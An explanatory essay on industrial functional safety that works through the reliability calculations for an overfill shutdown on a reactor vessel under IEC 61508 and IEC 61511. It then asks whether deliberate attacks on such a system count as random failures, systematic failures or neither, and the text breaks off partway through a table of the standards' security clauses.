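# Random-Fault Assumptions in Functional Safety and Intelligent Adversaries

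## What functional safety promises and how an automatic stop is built

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the main standards in the field, illustrates the idea with an electric motor in its basic guide, IEC (2004). A heat sensor in the motor's windings that cuts the power before they overheat is an example of functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to detect anything or act.

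Functional safety specifies what such a device must do and how reliably it must do it. The same guide describes a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When a worker lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. This protective action is called the safety function. The standards grade its reliability using four safety integrity levels (SIL), each corresponding to a range of failure probabilities, with SIL 4 the strictest. Safety in this field means freedom from unacceptable risk, so an engineer who asks for SIL 2 accepts that the stop will sometimes fail and sets a limit on how often.

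### From the sensor to the valve

The machine, vessel or train that can do the harm is called the equipment under control. An ordinary control system runs it. In a process plant, this is the basic process control system (BPCS), which keeps levels, pressures and temperatures where the operators want them. When a disturbance is too large or too sudden for the BPCS to handle, or the BPCS itself has failed, the plant may need a safety function. Each occasion when it does is called a demand. The safety instrumented system (SIS), a second set of sensors, logic and valves that takes no part in ordinary control, responds to demands by carrying out safety functions.

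*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), explains that the SIS is kept separate so that a fault in another system does not prevent it from acting. This separation is not possible in railway signalling and much machinery, where the control functions are themselves safety functions. It is usually possible in process plants, where demands are rare. The standards define low-demand operation as no more than about one demand a year on average for a given function. An SIS in such a plant therefore spends nearly all its life waiting. A part that breaks during this time may go unnoticed until a demand occurs or a technician carries out a proof test, a periodic check meant to reveal hidden failures so that they can be repaired.

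For example, a reactor vessel fills through a feed line, and the BPCS holds the level steady with its own gauge and control valve. If the control valve sticks open, the level rises, and the vessel overfills unless something else closes the feed. This situation is the demand, and the safety function is to shut off the feed when the level is too high.

Three level transmitters, separate from the BPCS gauge, measure the liquid. Each sends a current of between 4 and 20 milliamps, rising with the level, down its own cable to a single safety controller. The controller compares each reading with a trip setting, say 90 per cent full. If at least two readings exceed it, the controller switches off its output to a solenoid, a small electrical pilot valve that has been holding air pressure against a spring in the shut-off valve on the feed line. Without current, the solenoid lets the air escape, the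 spring closes the shut-off valve, and the feed stops. The whole path from the transmitters to the shut-off valve is the stop channel.

Engineers write the counting rule as 2oo3, for two out of three. (In voting, "channel" has the narrower meaning of one member of the group, here one transmitter.) A transmitter stuck at a low reading cannot block a stop, because the other two can outvote it, and one stuck at a high reading cannot cause a stop by itself. NTNU's *Concepts and Requirements* describes this as a hardware fault tolerance of one, meaning that the group still works after one transmitter fails but not after a second does. The controller and the shut-off valve have no backup, so if either fails, the safety function is lost. The controller usually serves other safety functions in the plant too. Lundteigen considers such sharing generally acceptable because the scenarios behind the different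 functions are unlikely to occur at the same time.

The vessel also has an engineering workstation, an ordinary computer with special software that lets technicians reprogram the safety controller and change the trip setting. A data link connects the controller to the BPCS so that operators can see the safety readings on their usual screens. The automatic stop works without either. Lundteigen explains that analysts sometimes leave such parts outside the boundary of a safety function, provided that the parts do not directly prevent the function from working. The workstation may not meet that condition, because it can rewrite the controller's program.

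### Which way a part fails

IEC 61511, the standard for the process industry, distinguishes dangerous failures from safe ones. A dangerous failure impedes or disables a safety action, as when a shut-off valve has rusted open and will not close when the level rises. A safe failure favours the action and so produces a stop that the plant did not need. For example, a solenoid whose coil has burnt out releases its air at once and closes the valve, even though the vessel was in no trouble. The labels depend on the component's job. Failure to close is dangerous in a valve that must close to protect the plant, but safe in one that must open (Lundteigen, 2026, *Reliability and Safety Analysis*).

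Designers can turn dangerous failures into safe ones, usually through de-energise-to-trip design, in which the equipment runs only while power holds the stop off, so losing power causes the stop. The solenoid on the example vessel works this way. Many transmitters also force their output outside the valid range when they detect an internal fault, to mark the reading as unreliable. The example vessel's controller counts any current outside 4 to 20 milliamps as a vote to stop, so a severed cable, which carries no current, also counts as a vote. Other plants might raise an alarm instead.

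This causes needless shutdowns, which interrupt production and, in a large plant, bring some risk during restart. It also assumes that stopping is safe. An aircraft has to keep flying to the nearest airport, a nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water moving, and some chemical reactions have to run to completion because an interruption could let them run away. For the example vessel, we assume that the safe state is a closed feed valve.

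Fail-safe design handles a list of foreseeable faults, chiefly lost power, lost communication and lost air or hydraulic pressure. It does not cover a reading that is wrong but within range. The controller treats a level signal of twelve milliamps as a half-full vessel, whether the liquid or something else produced the current.

### Random hardware failure and systematic failure

The standards also sort failures by cause. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time and results from physical degradation such as corrosion, fatigue or wear. A systematic failure has a definite cause in specification, design, software or procedure, and it recurs under the same conditions until someone removes that cause. Lundteigen gives the example of a smoke detector that may be in perfect order but never detect smoke because it is in the wrong place. On the vessel, a technician who enters the trip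 setting as 98 instead of 90 creates a systematic fault, and the automatic stop will respond late to every overfill, however new the hardware is.

Engineers can calculate the probability of random hardware failures because they can count them. Thousands of similar valves wear out in similar service, and dividing the number of failures by the hours of operation gives a failure rate. From that rate, engineers calculate the probability that a particular valve will have failed when it is needed. They have no such count for a mistyped setting, which is either present or absent and is permanently removed once corrected. Software does not wear out, and IEC 61508, the general standard from which IEC 61511 derives, classes every software failure as systematic. The standards therefore handle systematic failures through the quality of the work, requiring written specifications, checks at each stage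 of a project, control over changes, competent staff and independent assessment, with stricter demands at higher SILs.

The division emerged from a debate about using computers in shutdown systems. Lundteigen (2026) recounts in *Functional Safety* that until the 1980s, plants built their shutdown logic from electromechanical relays, which engineers found comparatively easy to understand and check. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety engineers doubted that they belonged in a shutdown system. A software fault could stay hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it. Programs were also much easier to modify than hard wiring, and engineers at the time worried that updates would introduce faults by accident.

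Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), issued a booklet called *Microprocessors in Industry* in 1981. According to Bell's *Guidance on the Use of Programmable Electronic Systems* (1986), the HSE consulted widely on three guidance documents in August 1984. It published its guidelines in 1987, and the responses showed a demand for a general standard, which the IEC began drafting.

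Brazendale (1995), writing from inside the HSE, explained in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* why the draft combined management rules with technical ones. An analysis of 34 incidents suggested that most control-system failures began with an inadequate specification. Brazendale granted that the sample was too small for statistical significance, though studies of software pointed the same way. If the specification is wrong, testing the finished system will not expose the error, because the system does what the specification asks. It is also impossible to test a computer on every combination of inputs it may meet. The draft therefore placed the emphasis "on preventing mistakes rather than on finding them by testing". The drafters also saw great danger in relying on reliability figures, which Brazendale called "the numbers game", and they capped the reliability that anyone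 could claim for a single system.

In plants, the two classes are harder to separate than their definitions imply. Manufacturers leave systematic faults out of their published failure rates because they cannot foresee how buyers will install and use a device. But failures in service often have systematic causes, and Lundteigen expects these to be the larger contributor. Maintenance crews seldom have time to trace every cause and remove it completely, so some faults recur at irregular intervals and are counted alongside failures from wear. A failure rate from the field therefore reflects past failures of both kinds, which makes it a more realistic guide to ordinary operation but also ties it to the conditions in which the data were collected.

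### The general standard and its process-industry version

The IEC published IEC 61508 in 1998, and the second edition, from 2010, is still in force. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* gives early 2027 as the release date for the third edition. Voting on the first part of that edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a listing in Genorma's standards catalogue.

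IEC 61508 covers safety systems that use electrical, electronic or programmable technology in any industry, and other committees have adapted it for nuclear plants, machinery and cars. IEC 61511, first published in 2003, adapts it for process plants. Brazendale quotes the terms of reference for IEC 61511, which required it to conform to IEC 61508. The IEC (2026) now sells the 2016 edition of its main part, with an amendment from 2017.

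Lundteigen calls IEC 61508 the manufacturers' standard and IEC 61511 the end users' standard. The maker of the vessel's safety controller would have it certified against IEC 61508. The plant owner, usually with an engineering contractor, would use IEC 61511 to decide that the vessel needs a high-level stop, set its SIL, assemble it from certified or well-proven parts, and test and maintain it for the 15 to 30 years that such systems stay in service.

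### Forging, jamming and suppressing

This scheme was developed around failures caused by wear and honest mistakes, and the IEC's 2004 guide left precautions against unauthorised persons outside the scope of IEC 61508. An attacker can interfere with a stop channel in three main ways.

Forging means creating a false signal. Someone who connects a current source to two of the transmitter cables can send the controller two readings of 95 per cent while the vessel is half full. The controller counts two votes and closes the feed valve unnecessarily.

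Jamming means blocking the signal path, most crudely by cutting the same two cables. On the example vessel, both currents fall to zero, and the controller counts two votes and again stops the feed. If the engineers had chosen to discard bad readings and raise an alarm, while still requiring two votes, the same cuts would leave only one working transmitter, and the controller could not stop the feed during a real overfill.

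To suppress a stop is to prevent a true demand from triggering it, by any means. For example, an intruder at the engineering workstation could load a program that keeps the solenoid energised at every liquid level. The transmitters would measure the rising liquid correctly and all three readings would reach the controller, but the valve would stay open.

The terms overlap because forging and jamming are means, while suppression is a result. Forged readings of 50 per cent on two cables during a real overfill would suppress the stop, as the altered program does. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* describes similar interference with a reactor's temperature trip, in which a person or malicious software blocks the sensor inputs or changes the safety function so that it omits some of the necessary actions.

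With the altered program, every transmitter, cable and valve still works, and a failure rate for any of them would be as accurate as it was the day before. The reliability argument for the vessel starts from how often such parts fail when nobody is trying to make them fail. Which parts of that argument still hold when someone chooses the failures?

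## How the probability of a failed stop is calculated

The reliability argument for the example vessel starts with the owner deciding how often an overfill is tolerable. That target limits how often the high-level stop may fail. The standards express this limit on one of two scales, depending on how often the plant needs the stop.

When demands are rare, engineers use the probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the average probability that the safety function does not act when needed. One divided by the PFD is the risk reduction factor (RRF). A stop that fails once in 500 demands has an RRF of 500, so it makes the accident 500 times rarer. For functions needed more than once a year, or all the time, engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. According to the first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), this is because a rarely used function can break without harm until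 something else goes wrong in the process, while the failure of a continuously working function is enough by itself to create the hazard.

| SIL | PFD (low demand) | RRF | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

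Each grade is ten times stricter than the one below it. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), written for engineers at particle accelerators, explains that the two scales differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly that many hours (8,760). The strictest figures in the table, 10⁻⁵ on demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, are also the lowest that IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) allows anyone to claim for a single system, because relatively complex systems cannot at present do better. In Carrone's view, nobody can show that a system containing software has met the hourly rates, so the rates serve to set how rigorous the development must be.

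### One transmitter, tested once a year

In a single level transmitter, for example, dangerous failures that the diagnostics miss might occur at a constant rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is one failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of service, so a company with a thousand such transmitters should expect about nine a year. Failures that the diagnostics catch matter much less, because a crew can repair them within hours.

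A technician tests the transmitter every T = 8,760 hours. Assume for now that the test finds every fault and that the repair is quick. Just after a test, the probability that the transmitter has failed is zero. After t hours it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt as long as λt is small. The probability therefore climbs in an almost straight line to λT and falls back to zero at the next test. Since a demand may come at any point in the year, what matters is the average height of this sawtooth:

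PFD ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

With the numbers above, the PFD is 4.4×10⁻³ and the RRF about 230, in the SIL 2 band. The formula includes a factor of one half because a hidden fault arises, on average, midway between two tests and so stays hidden for half the interval. Testing twice as often therefore lowers the PFD as much as using a transmitter that fails half as often. The fuller formula in IEC 61508-6, which The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) sets out, also counts the repair time. An eight-hour repair adds only 8 hours to an average hidden time of 4,380 hours, so it barely changes the PFD.

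### Two and three transmitters

If either of two transmitters can trigger the stop (1oo2), the pair fails only when both have failed. If the failures are independent, the probability that both have failed at time t is (λt)², and its average over the interval is (λT)²/3, or 2.6×10⁻⁵.

Squaring the single transmitter's average gives (λT)²/4, which is too low. The crew tests both transmitters on the same day, so both are most likely to be faulty late in the same interval. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015) warn in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* that, in general, the analyst has to combine the probabilities at each moment before averaging them.

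The example vessel uses 2oo3 voting, and its transmitters cannot trigger a stop once any two of them have failed. Three transmitters form three pairs, so the probability of this at time t is about 3(λt)², and the average is (λT)², or 7.7×10⁻⁵. This is three times the average for 1oo2, even though 2oo3 uses one more transmitter. The benefit of the third transmitter is that it takes two false high readings to shut the feed, instead of one as in 1oo2.

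All three results follow the same pattern. With MooN voting, the stop fails once k = N − M + 1 channels have failed. The average probability of a failed stop is the number of ways to choose k channels from N, multiplied by (λT)ᵏ and divided by k + 1.

At 7.7×10⁻⁵, the three transmitters together appear to reach the SIL 4 band, although each alone is in the SIL 2 band. This result ought to arouse suspicion, because SIL 4 performance is so hard to achieve and maintain that IEC tells process plants to avoid SIL 4 functions where they reasonably can. The calculation assumes that two transmitters never fail from a shared cause.

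### The beta factor

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several channels. For example, freezing weather can block the sensing lines of all three transmitters, or a technician can miscalibrate all three. Engineers usually account for these failures with the beta factor, β, the fraction of each channel's dangerous failures assumed to affect every channel at once. For these failures, the group behaves like a single channel with a failure rate of βλ, which adds βλT/2 to the PFD.

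With β at 5 per cent, the extra term is 2.2×10⁻⁴.

| Arrangement | Independent failures only | With β = 5% | Band of the final figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transmitter | 4.4×10⁻³ | 4.4×10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| 1oo2 | 2.6×10⁻⁵ | 2.4×10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| 2oo3 | 7.7×10⁻⁵ | 3.0×10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |

(Strictly, the independent part should use only the remaining 95 per cent of λ. This lowers the 2oo3 figure to 2.9×10⁻⁴, so the simple sum is slightly cautious.)

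About three quarters of the 2oo3 figure now comes from the common-cause term. Adding transmitters would barely help, because while β stays at 5 per cent, the group's PFD cannot fall below a twentieth of a single transmitter's. Carrone also notes that shared failures usually dominate in redundant systems, and describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its active guidance unit and the backup ran identical software, and both shut down when they met a number too large for the software to handle. The backup shut down one 72-millisecond data cycle before the active unit. Even a high β would not have accounted for this failure, because the method in IEC 61508-6 covers only common causes related to hardware. The standards address shared software faults through requirements on the quality of the work.

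Engineers set β more by judgement than by counting failures. IEC 61508-6 provides scoring tables, but the 61508 Association observes that engineers typically take the most conservative value without a proper evaluation. The standard also raises β for some arrangements. A 2oo3 group needs 1.5 times the β of a 1oo2 pair, because one event has more ways to disable two transmitters when there are three. If the 5 per cent were a figure for a pair, the vessel's β would be 7.5 per cent and its PFD about 4×10⁻⁴, still within SIL 3.

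Once the inputs are fixed, the arithmetic is dependable. Brissaud and Oliveira calculated failure probabilities for the same systems with approximate equations and three more elaborate techniques: fault trees, which trace combinations of failures; Markov models, which follow a system from state to state; and Petri nets, which they ran as 100 million simulated histories. For a 2oo3 group with β at 5 per cent and tests every six months, the fault tree gave 5.48×10⁻⁴, the simulation 5.47×10⁻⁴ and the equations 5.49×10⁻⁴. They skipped the Markov model for this group because it would have needed 35 states. With much higher failure rates and poorer tests, the equations gave a result 28.5 per cent above the simulation, but those inputs were outside the range for which the equations are valid. The vessel's λT of 0.009 is well within that range. The agreement supports only the mathematics, because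 they gave every method the same constant failure rates and the same β.

### From the transmitters to the whole channel

The figure of 3.0×10⁻⁴ covers only the voted transmitters. The stop also fails if the safety controller or the shut-off valve fails. When the probabilities are small, the analyst adds the PFDs of the three parts.

The 61508 Association calculates the probability of a failed stop for a pressure-protection function with three transmitters, a duplicated controller and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. With yearly tests, the transmitters contribute 2.4×10⁻⁴ to this probability, the controller 1.9×10⁻⁶ and the valves 1.05×10⁻³. The total is 1.3×10⁻³, a risk reduction factor (RRF) of 777. The valves account for four fifths of the total, and the function falls in the SIL 2 band although its transmitters alone would reach SIL 3.

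The Association then uses less favourable inputs. The 1.5 multiplier on β lowers the RRF to 717. Assuming, more realistically, that proof tests find 90 per cent of the hidden faults in transmitters, 98 per cent in the controller and 85 per cent in valves lowers it to 295. The function is still SIL 2, but it would fail more than two and a half times as often as in the first calculation.

The example vessel has only one shut-off valve. The Association uses a failure rate of 2.1×10⁻⁶ per hour for a valve with its solenoid, which gives a single valve with a perfect yearly test a PFD of 9.2×10⁻³. That is about thirty times the PFD of the three transmitters and only just within SIL 2. An owner with money to spend on this vessel should buy a second valve before spending any on the voting.

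### From a failed stop to an accident

The PFD is the probability of failure when a demand occurs. The analyst multiplies it by the frequency of demands to find how often the vessel will overfill. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) extends this step to every safeguard against a given accident by multiplying the frequency of the triggering event by the PFD of each protection layer.

Suppose that the ordinary control system lets the level run away once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. This is close to the most favourable assumption that IEC allows. An analyst may not credit an ordinary BPCS with fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is about one in eleven years. If the transmitters were the only part of the stop channel that could fail, the result would be:

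0.1 demands a year × 3.0×10⁻⁴ = 3.0×10⁻⁵ hazardous events a year

That is one overfill in about 33,000 years. Including the single valve raises the channel's PFD to about 9.5×10⁻³ and shortens the interval to about a thousand years.

Each further layer multiplies the frequency by its own probability of failure. If an operator who hears a separate alarm closes the feed by hand nine times out of ten, the frequency falls by another factor of ten. In a worksheet from ABB, a maker of industrial control systems, a loss of cooling water could rupture a distillation column. The frequency of the triggering event, multiplied by the failure probabilities of the other layers, is 10⁻⁷ a year. A safety function with a PFD of 10⁻² reduces this to 10⁻⁹ a year, or one rupture in a billion years. That frequency is too low to check by observation, and its accuracy depends on the assumption that the layers do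 not fail together.

Designers also use the method in reverse to choose a SIL. If the owner tolerates one overfill in 5,000 years and expects a demand every ten years, the stop needs an RRF of 500, which falls within SIL 2. IEC 61508-5 includes LOPA in an informative annex, and plants may use other methods.

### What a SIL requires besides the number

The transmitter group needs more than a PFD of 3.0×10⁻⁴ to qualify as SIL 3. Under the weakest-link rule that Lundteigen and Rausand describe in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, a system must meet separate requirements for hardware, software and the avoidance of systematic failures, and it can claim only the lowest SIL it reaches on any of them.

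The hardware requirement covers both the PFD and a set of architectural constraints, which set a minimum level of redundancy whatever the calculation shows. One common route bases this minimum on the required SIL, the complexity of the component and its safe failure fraction (the share of its failures that are either safe or caught by diagnostics). Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a smart sensor with a safe failure fraction of 85 per cent. A group of these sensors that can survive one failure, whether 1oo2 or 2oo3, qualifies for SIL 2 at most. If the vessel's transmitters are of this kind, the constraint overrides the SIL 3 result.

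These constraints exist because engineers do not fully trust the PFD. Lundteigen and Rausand say they are meant to prevent over-optimistic figures from justifying too simple a design, and IEC cites both the number of assumptions in a design and the uncertainty of failure rates. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 added a second route. According to O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, designers may drop the safe failure fraction if the system has enough redundancy and users have supplied adequate failure data. Lundteigen and Rausand ask what the original table is based on and whether such prescriptive rules offer false comfort, but they still think the constraints help preserve good practice.

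Systematic failures have no failure rate and are instead covered by a grade called systematic capability, which the 2010 edition introduced. It expresses the confidence that a component's design and development meet the needs of a given SIL. The PFD leaves these failures out, but IEC allows the owner to claim the target PFD for a safety function if the project has met every requirement of the standard. The SIL on the certificate therefore combines a calculation about wear with a judgement that people have worked carefully. Carrone points out that even a faithfully followed development process does not prove that the product has reached its target.

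### Six premises

Six premises carry the calculation from a failure rate to a number of overfills per year. Each has a sound engineering case behind it.

1. Failure rates are stable, and engineers can estimate them from the past. A transmitter's many components degrade at different speeds, so across a large population the failures settle into a steady rate, as deaths do in life insurance. Replacing equipment before old age keeps the rate roughly constant. IEC requires field experience to support a claimed failure rate with at least 70 per cent confidence, and plants have to compare the failures they observe with the rate assumed in the design. The drafters of the next edition are strengthening this part. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of IEC 61508-6, keeps the PFD and beta-factor methods and adds an annex on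 estimating failure rates from field data with confidence intervals.

2. Channels fail independently, apart from the share in β. Corrosion inside one transmitter does nothing to the transmitter beside it. Designers strengthen the case by giving each instrument its own cable and its own connection to the vessel, and sometimes by buying from different makers or measuring in different ways. What remains in common, such as the weather and the maintenance crew, goes into β, which engineers can choose pessimistically.

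3. Failures of the stop are independent of demands. The formula λT/2 is an average over the whole test interval, so it holds only if a demand is no more likely to come while the stop is broken than at any other time. For the vessel this is reasonable. The event that creates the demand is a sticking control valve, and a sticking valve does not damage a separate level transmitter. The usual exception is shared or similar equipment. If the BPCS and the safety system used the same gauge, a low reading from it could cause the overfill and hide it too. IEC therefore requires an analysis of the overall risk before a plant shares a device in this way, and asks analysts to consider common causes even where the two systems merely use similar equipment.

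4. Protection layers fail independently. LOPA may multiply because the layers against one accident usually work on different principles: a spring-loaded relief valve needs neither the safety controller nor electricity, and a wall around the vessel has no moving parts. Donnelly, Abuhmida and Tubb (2022), in *The drift of industrial control systems to pseudo security*, name three ways in which layers become dependent: they share a component, they use the same type of device, or the same person operates them. Engineers know these cases and look for them. One of IEC's own prompts is whether the material that plugs the relief valves could also plug the sensors. The rules also limit how much any weak layer can contribute, since an ordinary BPCS that serves as a protection layer must be credited with an RRF below 10.

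5. Tests and diagnostics report truthfully. The sawtooth returns to zero only if the proof test finds the fault. Most proof tests are direct enough to deserve this trust: the technician commands the valve to close and watches it, or applies a known pressure to a transmitter and compares the reading. Where a test is incomplete, engineers can estimate how much it misses. The 61508 Association compares a valve test with the ways in which such valves are known to fail. Stroking, timing and inspecting the valve cover 85 per cent of recorded failures, and the remaining 15 per cent are internal leaks that only a leak test would find. The calculation then leaves those faults in place until an overhaul restores the valve to new condition. Diagnostics receive a similar discount, and the 2025 draft gives examples of how to include failures of the diagnostic function itself.

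6. An unneeded stop is safe. Safe failures do not enter the PFD at all, and for the example vessel this omission is harmless: a closed feed valve costs some production and leaves the liquid where it is. De-energise-to-trip design rests on the same premise. IEC does not take the premise for granted. Designers have to define the safe state for every safety function, set a maximum rate of spurious stops, and identify states that are safe singly but hazardous together, as when several vessels vent to the same flare at once. In ordinary operation such coincidences are rare, and operators have procedures for shutting down and restarting.

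## Is an attack a random failure, a systematic failure or neither?

The six premises describe failures that nobody chooses. The standards quantify the random ones and rely on careful work to prevent the systematic ones. An owner who wants to protect the example vessel from an intruder needs to know which treatment applies to an attack. If an attack counts as random, the analyst should add a term for it to the calculation. If it counts as systematic, the design work has to improve and the calculation stays the same. If it is neither, the owner needs a method that the safety standards may not contain.

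### Three ways to keep the valve open

Suppose the vessel's safety controller switches the solenoid through a relay. After years of service, the relay's contacts weld together. When the level rises, the controller switches off its output, but current still reaches the solenoid and the shut-off valve stays open.

A software bug can have the same effect. Suppose any message longer than 255 characters on the data link from the BPCS makes the controller's program hang for an hour, with the output frozen in its last state. The BPCS sends such a message about once a year, when an operator requests an unusually long report. If the timing is independent of the level, the bug disables the stop for one hour in 8,760 and adds 1.1×10⁻⁴ to the PFD. That is a little over a third of the figure for the three transmitters.

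Now suppose that someone finds the bug, gets access to the data link and sends a long message while the level is rising. If the vessel has not overfilled after an hour, the intruder sends another. The software has not changed, but the probability that the stop fails on this demand is close to 1, almost nine thousand times the probability that it would fail by chance.

### An attack as one more cause with a rate

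The argument for treating attacks like wear has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The owner wants to know how often the vessel will overfill, whatever the cause.
2. A probability can express uncertainty about any event, including what a person will do.
3. Records of past attacks can supply the figure, or expert judgement where records are thin.
4. The analyst should therefore add attacks to the calculation as one more cause of failure.

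IEC 61511 gives this some support, because its main security clause requires the likelihood of security events. The calculation is also simple. The vessel's whole stop channel has a PFD of about 9.5×10⁻³, just inside SIL 2. If an intruder held the valve open on one demand in a hundred, the PFD would roughly double to 1.9×10⁻², dropping the channel to SIL 1.

The worn relay fits the argument perfectly. The bug triggered by chance fits it better than one would expect from the standards' definitions. The bug is always there, but the long messages arrive irregularly, and as long as the operators keep their habits, an engineer could count the hours of hanging just as one counts relay failures. Plants already do something similar when their maintenance records mix recurring systematic faults with wear.

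Past records do not show how often a bug will cause a failure when someone is looking for it. A plant that nobody has attacked would have a record of one lost hour a year. If a description of the bug began to circulate, that frequency could change within a day without any change to the plant. Peter Ladkin, who works on system safety, gives an example in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*. Analysts might expect from experience that a reactor will overheat no more than once a year, but malicious interference could make it overheat daily.

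If an intruder waits for a rising level before causing the failure, λT/2 also stops being a guide to the chance of an overfill, because the failure now coincides with the demand. The owner may still assign a probability to the attack (engineers dispute whether such figures are useful), but it will not behave like the random failure rate λ.

Some malicious software can be treated statistically, as a random failure. Ladkin recounts a 1992 case in which a maintenance contractor, working remotely from an infected computer, loaded malware into a control system along with the maintenance work. Malware that spreads this way reaches a plant by chance rather than because someone aimed it there, so a count of cases across many sites might predict the next year's number fairly well.

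### A vulnerability as a systematic fault

A defender of the existing standards can argue that they have a place for attacks already:

1. A systematic failure has a definite cause in specification, design, software or procedure, and it recurs whenever its conditions recur.
2. A vulnerability is a cause of this kind, whether it is the message bug or a factory password that nobody changed.
3. The attacker merely brings about the conditions.
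4. The PFD leaves systematic failures out, so a successful attack does not contradict it.

*Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide from BSI, Britain's national standards body, treats deliberate action as a possible cause of systematic failure. It advises engineers to use security standards to work out how misuse and deliberate action might cause such failures. On this view, the failure of a worn relay is random, while a failure caused by a bug in message handling is systematic, whether the bug is triggered by accident or by an attacker. The view also has a practical merit, because fixing the bug prevents both the accidental failure and the deliberate one.

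The claim that SIL arithmetic never covered attacks is true only of the PFD, and the owner relies on a SIL, which includes more than that. IEC's 2025 voting draft of IEC 61508-1 keeps the rule that a project that meets every requirement may claim the target PFD. If a vulnerability is a systematic fault, a SIL 2 claim covers it too, and the quality work has to be good enough to defeat an attacker.

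In ordinary quality work, reviewers and testers concentrate on the conditions that the system is likely to meet, so the faults they miss tend to appear only in rare conditions. The vessel is therefore fairly safe from a long message sent by accident, but the rarity of such messages gives no protection against someone who sends one on purpose.

IEC avoids the problem by leaving precautions against unauthorised persons outside the standard. As a result, the standard covers a programmer's mistake but not the precautions against a person who exploits it. The fault is the same in both cases, so a classification based only on the fault cannot justify the difference.

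Some attacks also need no fault in the ordinary sense. An intruder with a stolen password can use the engineering workstation exactly as its maker intended. One could call the specification faulty for accepting a password alone, but only by a standard that would make every successful attack, including a physical one, a systematic failure. The label "systematic" would then give the owner no guidance in advance.

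### A trigger that searches for the fault

The remaining position is that attacks form a kind of their own, and it depends on how the trigger relates to the fault:

1. In wear and honest error, the triggering event does not occur because it will make the stop fail.
2. An attacker picks the trigger for exactly that reason.
3. An attacker also watches the defence and changes method when it improves.
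4. So neither a past failure rate nor the rarity of the triggering conditions shows how often the stop will fail under attack.

The two cases of the message bug can be compared fairly because they differ only in the trigger. Correcting the bug permanently ends the accidental failures, since operators will not look for another bug. An intruder may well look for one, or may attack the passwords or the cables instead.

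During a planned shutdown, with the feed already closed, an intruder could wear out the relay's contacts by switching it on and off thousands of times overnight. The contacts would fail through wear, as in a random hardware failure, but the intruder would have chosen which part failed and roughly when.

Vulnerabilities also age differently from other systematic faults. A mistyped trip setting is as dangerous in its twentieth year as in its first, but a safety controller can become easier to attack every year even if nobody touches it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) point out in *Security-Informed Safety* that security controls weaken as attackers become more capable and technology changes, which may shorten the planned life of installed equipment.

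Their paper concerns the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. They took an outline case for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump and examined how each claim would have to change to account for security. The hazards stayed the same, but the judgements about likelihood might change, "because we are no longer dealing with a benevolent threat model". The original outline covered whether the device would cope with benign future events, such as component failures. The revised outline adds malicious events and covers the supply chain in more detail, because a tester examines one device and the plant receives another that is supposed to be equivalent. It also has to cover the possibility that a software tool might insert malicious code or deliberately fail to report what it finds.

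The paper works through an outline without applying it to a real plant, so it cannot show how much an actual safety case would change. It does show where the benevolent assumption enters, which in the vessel's case is when the engineers write that long messages are rare.

BSI's guide supports this position too, although it also describes deliberate action as a cause of systematic failures. It lists 24 mistaken assumptions that safety and security teams make. One is that a system behaves predictably except when components fail, and that engineers can model those failures from historical data. The guide comments, "This is not generally how digital technology fails, especially due to adversary action." Another is that a system has only the properties in its specification, when components often have undocumented capabilities that an adversary may discover first. The guide also rejects the assumption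 that designers can identify every threat before they start, since new vulnerabilities and methods of attack appear throughout a system's life.

Triggers are better distinguished by whether they involve a search for a weakness than by whether they are malicious, because honest people also adapt to defences. BSI warns that frequent needless trips can tempt staff into improvised modifications, and a worker who tapes down a guard switch has studied the safeguard and found a way round it. Untargeted malware is malicious but does not adapt to the particular plant. Most deliberate attacks involve a search for a weakness, as does some well-meant tampering.

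By separating faults from triggers, the owner can treat the message bug as a systematic fault and the attack on it as a different kind of failure. The programmer has to repair the fault, but the trigger determines how much years without trouble should reassure the owner. Ten such years are decent evidence that the bug is a small risk if only accidental messages can reach the controller, but they are little evidence of that if an intruder can reach it too.

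For attacks of this kind, the analyst needs an adversarial failure model, which describes the failures an attacker with given access and capabilities can cause, without assigning rates. For the vessel, such a model would state that anyone who can send messages on the data link can freeze the output whenever they choose. Bloomfield and his co-authors similarly want a safety case to state who the attackers are, what resources they have and which outer protections it assumes.

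### What IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require

None of the security clauses in the two standards classifies attacks as random or systematic failures. They describe work for engineers to do, either as a requirement, which IEC standards mark with "shall", or as a recommendation, marked with "should".

| Clause | Force | What engineers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-1:2010, 7.4.2.3 | shall | Determine the hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including malevolent or unauthorised action |
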